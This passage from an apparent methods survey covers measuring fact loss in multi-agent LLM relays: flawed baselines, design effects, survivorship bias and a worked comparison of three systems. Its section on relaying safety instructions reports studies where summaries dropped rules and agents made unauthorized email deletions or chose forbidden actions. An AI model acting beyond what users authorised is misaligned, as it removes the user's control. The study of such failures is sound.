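| Communicating | 1.36 to 1.43 | 0.81 to 0.90 |
| Not communicating | 1.48 to 1.55 | 0.95 to 1.03 |

With the module on, agents that never communicated scored higher than those that did. Each communicating group's score was 0.91 to 0.94 times that of its matching isolated group, so communication reduced the distance. The original ratio exceeded 1 because it compared communicating image agents with isolated text agents, which mixed the effects of images and communication.

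The same problem affects the main result from real models. GPT-4o mini scored 1.72 with images and 1.02 with text, which Zewen Liu presents as confirmation that images increase the agents' influence on one another. The baseline was again text agents that did not communicate. Images may lead GPT-4o mini to favor some categories more strongly, whether or not the agents communicate. Running the image agents without communication would test this.

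"Communication" here also means something unusual, in that a program moves each agent's distribution 30% of the way toward the group average at every third step. This blending can't increase the agents' average distance from the even distribution, because the Jensen-Shannon divergence is convex (the distance of a mixture is never more than the average distance of its parts). The fall to 0.84 among simulated text agents is therefore the expected result of the blending. Zewen Liu calls it a genuine finding because it persisted without the image module, but that test left the blending in place.

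The most useful part of the paper is its audit of claims from Liu's own earlier work, which rejects or withholds support from three of four versions of the ratio:

- A claim that the structure of a network predicts influence failed against a random baseline (p = 0.59).
- A claim about combining types of input had no baseline. The submitted manuscript contained a placeholder where the analysis should have been.
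- A claim about memory had produced values of 0.00, 8.17 and 11.45, because the baseline changed between versions of the experiment.

The audit supports the remaining version, which compares a condition with the isolated text agents, but the lack of an image control weakens that support. An earlier result for text, a ratio of 3.3 from five runs, also disappeared in later runs. The ratio was close to 1 for agents with identical roles, with at least 15 runs, and 0.88 for agents with different roles, with 30 runs. The paper attributes this change to chance, but the later runs also corrected other parts of the setup.

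Even with a suitable baseline, the ratio would not measure shared knowledge. Two agents that always choose the same category are as far from an even distribution as two agents that always choose different ones. A variant that compares agents directly would distinguish these cases, but the paper reports conflicting values for it, such as 1.02 and 0.76 for the same simulated text condition.

### What counts as one observation

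Because facts from one text tend to survive or disappear together, counting them as independent results overstates precision. The *design effect*, which *GYROval* (2026) takes from survey research, measures by how much:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of facts per text and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of facts from the same text. Suppose a researcher relays 100 briefs once each, every brief contains twelve facts, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 0.3 · 11 = 4.3, so the 1,200 facts provide about as much information as 279 independent ones. If 80% of the facts survive, the 95% margin of error is about 4.7 points, whereas treating the facts as independent would give 2.3.

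A researcher can avoid estimating ρ by resampling whole briefs. A program draws 100 briefs at random from the 100, allowing repeats, and includes every run and every fact for each. It calculates retention, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the range of the middle 95% of results as the interval. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples groups of related results this way. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for the same purpose and warns that published intervals for reading tests, where several questions concern one passage, are probably too narrow.

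The program can also redraw s and f each time to include uncertainty about the grader. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* did both, resampling papers rather than pairs because its 65,704 pairs came from only 82 papers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise recommends intervals that reflect uncertainty from both the test data and the hand-labeled sample.

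The right unit of analysis depends on which outputs could have influenced each other. Agents in a network read one another's messages, so the unit is the whole discussion. The herding experiment by Hashemi and colleagues used 168,480 agents, but each model had only eight separate worlds under strong influence. With a single source text, the researcher can only resample runs.

These methods usually need at least about 50 units, according to *GYROval*. It reports that with 11 to 20 units, tests designed to have a 5% false-positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. For smaller experiments, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that a Bayesian model of the groups performed better than standard intervals.

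The rumor-chain audit used 20 texts. Its statistical model gave each chain its own average similarity but didn't group the five chains that started from the same text or allow similarity to decline at different rates in different chains. The p-value for the accuracy instruction (below 0.0001) may therefore be too small. Because the audit tested every text with all three instructions, a simpler analysis could calculate the difference between two instructions for each text and then test the 20 differences.

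### Comparing only the facts that survive

Some measures, such as the share of facts that kept their qualifiers, apply only to surviving facts. They can give a higher score to a chain that lost more. Suppose a source has 50 simple facts and 50 complicated ones, all with qualifiers, and two chains each preserve the qualifier on 90% of the simple facts they keep and 30% of the complicated ones. If chain A keeps all 100 facts and chain B drops every complicated one, A scores 60% and B scores 90%.

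| | Surviving facts | Facts with their qualifier | Share of surviving facts | Share of all source facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain A | 100 | 60 | 60% | 60% |
| Chain B | 50 | 45 | 90% | 45% |

Chain B appears much better at preserving qualifiers only because it lost the facts whose qualifiers were hardest to preserve. On the 50 facts that both chains kept, each preserved the qualifiers 90% of the time. This comparison leaves out the facts that chain B lost, so the researcher should also report the share of all source facts that each chain preserved.

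The same bias may partly explain the stability of Zeng's JSON messages, which had already lost a fifth of their facts at the first hop. A fairer test would follow only the facts that survived the first hop in both formats. Zeng's results for planted names are limited in a similar way, because the program could replace the owner's name only in chains where that name had survived three hops. The results may not apply to a name altered at the start.

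Discarding chains that crash or produce unreadable files can also skew the results, because the remaining chains may come from easier texts. Counting the facts in failed chains as lost shows what a user of the system would receive. Reporting the completed chains separately then shows how much of the loss came from failed chains and how much from relaying.

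## A worked comparison in which the standards disagree

Different measures can rank the same systems differently. The example below is invented and uses round numbers so that readers can check every score by hand.

Suppose a longer version of the water brief contains 20 atomic facts, three of them false because the laboratory made mistakes. Three systems each give the brief to five agents. After the agents discuss it, each writes eight statements, so each system produces 40.

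- In system A, all five agents state the same eight facts from the brief.
- In system B, the agents state 16 facts from the brief once each. They also make 24 different claims, once each, that appear nowhere in the brief.
- In system C, the agents state all 20 facts twice, including the three false ones.

With a perfect grader, the scores are:

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact recoverability | 8/20 = 0.40 | 16/20 = 0.80 | 20/20 = 1.00 |
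| Share of statements the source supports | 40/40 = 1.00 | 16/40 = 0.40 | 40/40 = 1.00 |
| Share of statements true of the world | 0.63 to 1.00 | 0.33 to 1.00 | 34/40 = 0.85 |
| Hill-Shannon diversity | 8 | 40 | 20 |
| Hill-Shannon diversity, supported claims only | 8 | 16 | 20 |

The counts determine how much of C's output is true, but not how much of A's or B's. If A's eight facts include all three false ones, only five, or 63%, are true. The possible range for B is wider because its 24 additions could be true or false.

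A and B are the hardest to rank. B preserves twice as many facts, while A adds nothing. Researchers often combine the first two rows into an *F1 score*, the harmonic mean of recoverability R and supported share P:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

This gives 0.57 for A and 0.53 for B, a near tie between two systems with opposite faults.

*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) found a similar conflict in real outputs. Models explained decisions in Formula 1 races, and a program derived the complete list of relevant facts from timing data. In Portuguese, grok-4.3 had the highest supported share of six models (89%) but the lowest F1 score, because it covered only 46% of the relevant facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest supported share (82%) and the highest F1 score. The conflict was weaker in English, where grok-4.3 had the highest F1 score and the second-highest supported share.

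All the scores in the table also assume a reader who sees all 40 statements. If each of C's agents states eight different facts, a reader who sees only one agent's output gets eight facts from C, the same as from A, so C's advantage depends on someone collecting the outputs.

### How much B's variety is worth

B's diversity of 40 is twice the number of facts in the brief. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that noisy or irrelevant text can raise a diversity score, and recommends scoring only texts that meet a basic standard of quality. Counting only the claims the source supports lowers B's score to 16 and puts C first.

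*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) uses a related measure, the number of different valid outputs divided by the total number of outputs. If "valid" means supported by the source, A scores 0.20, B 0.40 and C 0.50. Both repetition and unsupported claims lower the score. C would score 1.00 if it stated each fact once, although its readers would learn nothing more.

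B's figure of 40 has another problem. All 40 of its claims occur once and none occurs twice, so the estimated coverage is

Ĉ = 1 − (40/40) · [(39 · 40) / (39 · 40 + 2 · 0)] = 0

The sample therefore gives no sign that B is running out of new claims, so 40 is not a reliable estimate of the variety it can produce. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), the 27-model study described earlier, thins its samples to the lowest coverage found among its systems, but doing that here would leave nothing to compare.

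A and C have no claims that occur only once, so their estimated coverage is 1, even though A left out most of the brief.

Running B again would help. If the second run produced the same 40 claims, coverage would rise to 1 and diversity would stay at 40. If it repeated the 16 facts but invented 24 new claims, coverage would be only about 0.40, and the diversity of the combined statements would rise to about 61 entirely because of the new inventions.

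### Grader errors and a sample of 20

Now suppose that the grader finds 95% of the facts that are present and wrongly reports 5% of those that are missing. The expected scores for recoverability are

A: 0.95 · 0.40 + 0.05 · 0.60 = 0.41

B: 0.95 · 0.80 + 0.05 · 0.20 = 0.77

C would score 0.95. The ranking doesn't change, but the gap between A and B shrinks from 40 points to 36. By a formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, this grader's two kinds of error cancel out when half the facts survive. It overstates recoverability below that point and understates it above. The usual correction recovers 0.40 and 0.80. (These are averages over many gradings, since no grader can report 8.2 facts out of 20.)

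A sample of 20 facts also leaves a wide margin of error. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for small samples, is

[p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n is the number of facts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For A's 8 of 20, the interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.61.

Even that interval is too narrow, because the formula treats the 20 facts as independent although they all come from one brief. If the outcomes had a correlation of 0.3, the design effect would be 1 + 0.3 · 19 = 6.7. The 20 facts would then be worth about three independent ones, and the interval would run from 0.08 to 0.83. A researcher with only one brief can't estimate the correlation, and needs to relay more briefs to find out how much recoverability varies between them. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adjusting for related questions roughly tripled the standard error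 on one reading test but added only 10% on another.

The Wilson interval also assumes a perfect grader. Suppose people had tested the grader on 100 present facts and 100 missing ones, and it made five mistakes on each set. If it then reported 8 of A's 20 facts as present, the method in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* would give an interval from 0.18 to 0.63, without accounting for related facts.

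Counting repeated statements separately makes the interval misleadingly narrow. Checking each of A's five agents for each of the 20 facts gives 40 successes in 100 checks, with an interval of 0.31 to 0.50. But the five agents said the same things, so the extra 80 checks add almost no information about which facts survive. *GYROval* calls this error pseudoreplication.

B's interval is 0.58 to 0.92, which slightly overlaps A's. The overlap doesn't settle whether the systems differ, because both relayed the same facts and comparing them fact by fact is more sensitive. If B kept all eight of the facts A kept, it did better on eight facts and worse on none, which would rarely happen by chance (p = 0.008). If B kept only four of those eight, it did better on 12 and worse on four, which is weaker evidence (p = 0.077). Both cases give the same totals, so researchers should publish the result for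 each fact as well. These p-values also treat the facts as independent, so both are probably too low.

### Relaying safety instructions

If the 20 facts are safety instructions, C is the best choice because it neither drops nor adds anything. But someone must check the instructions before the relay, since C passes on all three errors, and whoever acts on the instructions must receive the complete output.

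Choosing between A and B depends on which instructions they lost. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, propose a weighted form of recall:

weighted recall = (total weight of the facts covered) / (total weight of all the facts)

Suppose that four of the 20 instructions are prohibitions with a weight of 1 each, and the other 16 have a weight of 0.25 each, for a total weight of 8. If B lost exactly the four prohibitions, its weighted recall is 4/8 = 0.50. If A kept all four prohibitions and four other instructions, its weighted recall is 5/8 ≈ 0.63, and it overtakes B.

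Jafari and colleagues have a model set the weights by rating how relevant each fact is to the question and how central it is to the topic. For safety instructions, the weights should instead reflect how much harm losing each one could cause, because a prohibition may be the most important line in the brief even if it is peripheral to the topic.

Real systems do lose prohibitions more often than other content. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 coding sessions in which an agent had replaced its history with a summary. The summaries dropped 6% of the users' requirements for what to build, but 37% of their instructions about what not to do or touch and 36% of those about how to work. The total loss was 19% according to one grading model and 24.5% according to another.

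In a separate software task, the agents received three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted an average of 0.9 rules, and the tenth omitted 1.9. Some of this rise may reflect the mix of models, since the two GPT models omitted more rules than Claude Opus 4.6 and probably wrote more of the late summaries. Task scores wouldn't have revealed the loss, because for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 they barely changed with how often the agent summarized.

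Losing a rule can quickly affect what an agent does. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent cleaning up an inbox needed the user's approval to delete email. It made no unauthorized deletions in 100 sessions before its history was summarized, but made them in 30 sessions afterward. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the rule. Restating the rule reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions to 13, so an agent can still break a rule that is in its context.

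A message can also mention a rule without conveying that it is binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a reviewer noted that a document lacked the approval it needed. The handoff message called the approval a formality, and the next agent tried to send the document. A grader that checked only whether the message mentioned the approval would have counted the fact as preserved.

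Sun and colleagues also replayed 64 handoffs, most of which had weakened a rule in this way, in two setups each. The next agent chose a forbidden action in 85% of the runs. Restoring the full rule reduced this to zero. Telling the agent to check for authorization reduced it to 1.6% but left the handoffs as damaged as before, so a test of the final action would have missed the damage. The 85% is partly due to the test's design, which had the agent treat the handoff as authoritative and not stop for mere caveats.

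C's perfect recoverability is therefore not enough for this use. For each rule, a grader should check that the message still includes what the rule forbids, what would lift it, who can lift it and what to do in the meantime.

### Surveying a disputed question

For a survey of what the brief contains, C is again the best choice, with 20 supported claims to B's 16 and A's 8. Kirsten and colleagues suggest setting a minimum number of valid answers that suits the purpose. With a minimum of 15, B and C would pass and A would fail.

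But a disputed question usually extends beyond one source, and B could then offer more true claims than C. Only 17 of C's claims are true. B states between 13 and 16 true facts from the brief, depending on how many of the false ones it kept, so it would need only two to five true claims among its 24 additions to exceed C's total. That is possible, since a claim that lacks support isn't necessarily false. Jafari and colleagues checked six models' long answers against retrieved documents and found, for every model, more claims that lacked support than claims that contradicted the evidence.

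Until someone checks the additions, B's output is more useful as a list of leads than as a survey. A researcher with time to check 24 claims might start from C and add whatever holds up from B, but without those checks, C alone is the better choice.

Neither diversity nor recoverability measures whether a survey is balanced. A's eight facts could all favor replacing the pipes, and agreement among its five agents would add no evidence, because they all read the same brief. The researcher should list the positions in the source and check that each one is still present and still attributed to the people who hold it.

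Deciding in advance which facts matter is risky here because the parties may disagree about that too. It also affects the score. Wan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 groups in DelibTrace's fully connected news discussions retained 32% of the facts labeled critical but only 20% of all facts.

### Keeping a public record

None of the three outputs is fit to publish as a public record without further checks. C is the best draft because checking its 20 distinct claims would yield 17 true ones and three errors to correct. A needs only eight checks but can provide at most eight true claims. B needs 40 checks, and nobody can tell beforehand how many of its claims will pass.

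C's perfect supported share is the most misleading score for this purpose. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), which proposes labels for checking summaries, assumes that the source does not contradict outside knowledge. That assumption fails for three of C's facts, and only checking against an independent reference would reveal them.

A public record also needs suitable sources. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) scores the suitability of a cited source separately from how faithfully an answer represents it. Its five-level faithfulness scale accounts for claims that drop a qualifier or reverse the source's meaning, which a "supported" or "unsupported" label can miss. Most of the models it tested cited unsuitable sources nearly twice as often on high-stakes topics as on others. C would score well on faithfulness even if its source were poor.

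### Matching measures to failures

The counts for A, B and C don't measure how well another agent could use the outputs. If a task needs two facts chosen at random from the 20, A contains both with probability (8/20) · (7/19) ≈ 15%, compared with 63% for B and 100% for C. A's recoverability of 40% therefore overstates how often it would support such a task.

Counting facts and testing the next agent can also lead to the same conclusion. In ten of Liu's text worlds, gpt-6.1-sol's ordinary notes contained 24% of the rules, and notes written from the full record contained 47%. Writing from the full record recovered at least 70% of the score lost in the chain. But a fact count can't replace the test, because the designer's notes would have received a perfect fact count even though they failed until someone reworded them.

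The table lists the main measures with the failures each can detect and miss.

| Measure | Failure it detects | Failure it misses | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact recoverability | Source facts missing from the output | Added claims, errors in the source, rules that no longer bind | A list of source facts and a tested grader |
| Importance-weighted recall | Loss of the facts that matter most | Added claims, errors in the source, badly chosen weights | The same list, with a weight for each fact |
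| Share supported by the source | Additions and distortions | Omissions and errors in the source | The source, and the output split into claims |
| Share supported by a reference corpus | False claims, including those inherited from the source | Omissions, and errors the corpus doesn't cover | A dated, independent corpus with separate labels for contradicted and uncovered claims |
| Hill-Shannon diversity of all claims | A few claims crowding out the rest | Invented claims, and the replacement of one claim by another | Claims grouped by meaning, with enough repetition to estimate coverage |
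| Diversity of supported claims | A narrower range of supported claims | Loss of valid claims from outside the source | The same groups, with a support label for each |
| Effect of an agent's own evidence | Agents following others whatever their own evidence | Lost facts, and errors that all the agents share | Control over what each agent sees, and many repeated runs |
| Persistence of a planted error | Errors that later agents fail to remove | Kinds of error that nobody planted | Copies of the same chain with and without the error |
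| Retention of qualifiers, speakers and conditions | Claims that become too certain, too general or unattributed | Facts that disappear entirely | Source facts with these attachments marked |
| Spread of chains from different starting texts | Convergence on one tone or level of certainty | Loss of particular facts | Several starting texts, each relayed several times |
| Check of a rule's force | Rules that the output mentions but no longer treats as binding | Loss of facts unrelated to the rule | What each rule forbids, what lifts it, who can lift it, and the fallback |
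| Next agent's score | Losses that harm the chosen tasks | Losses that the tasks don't depend on or that the agent can make good | Tasks with known answers, plus runs with the full record and with nothing |
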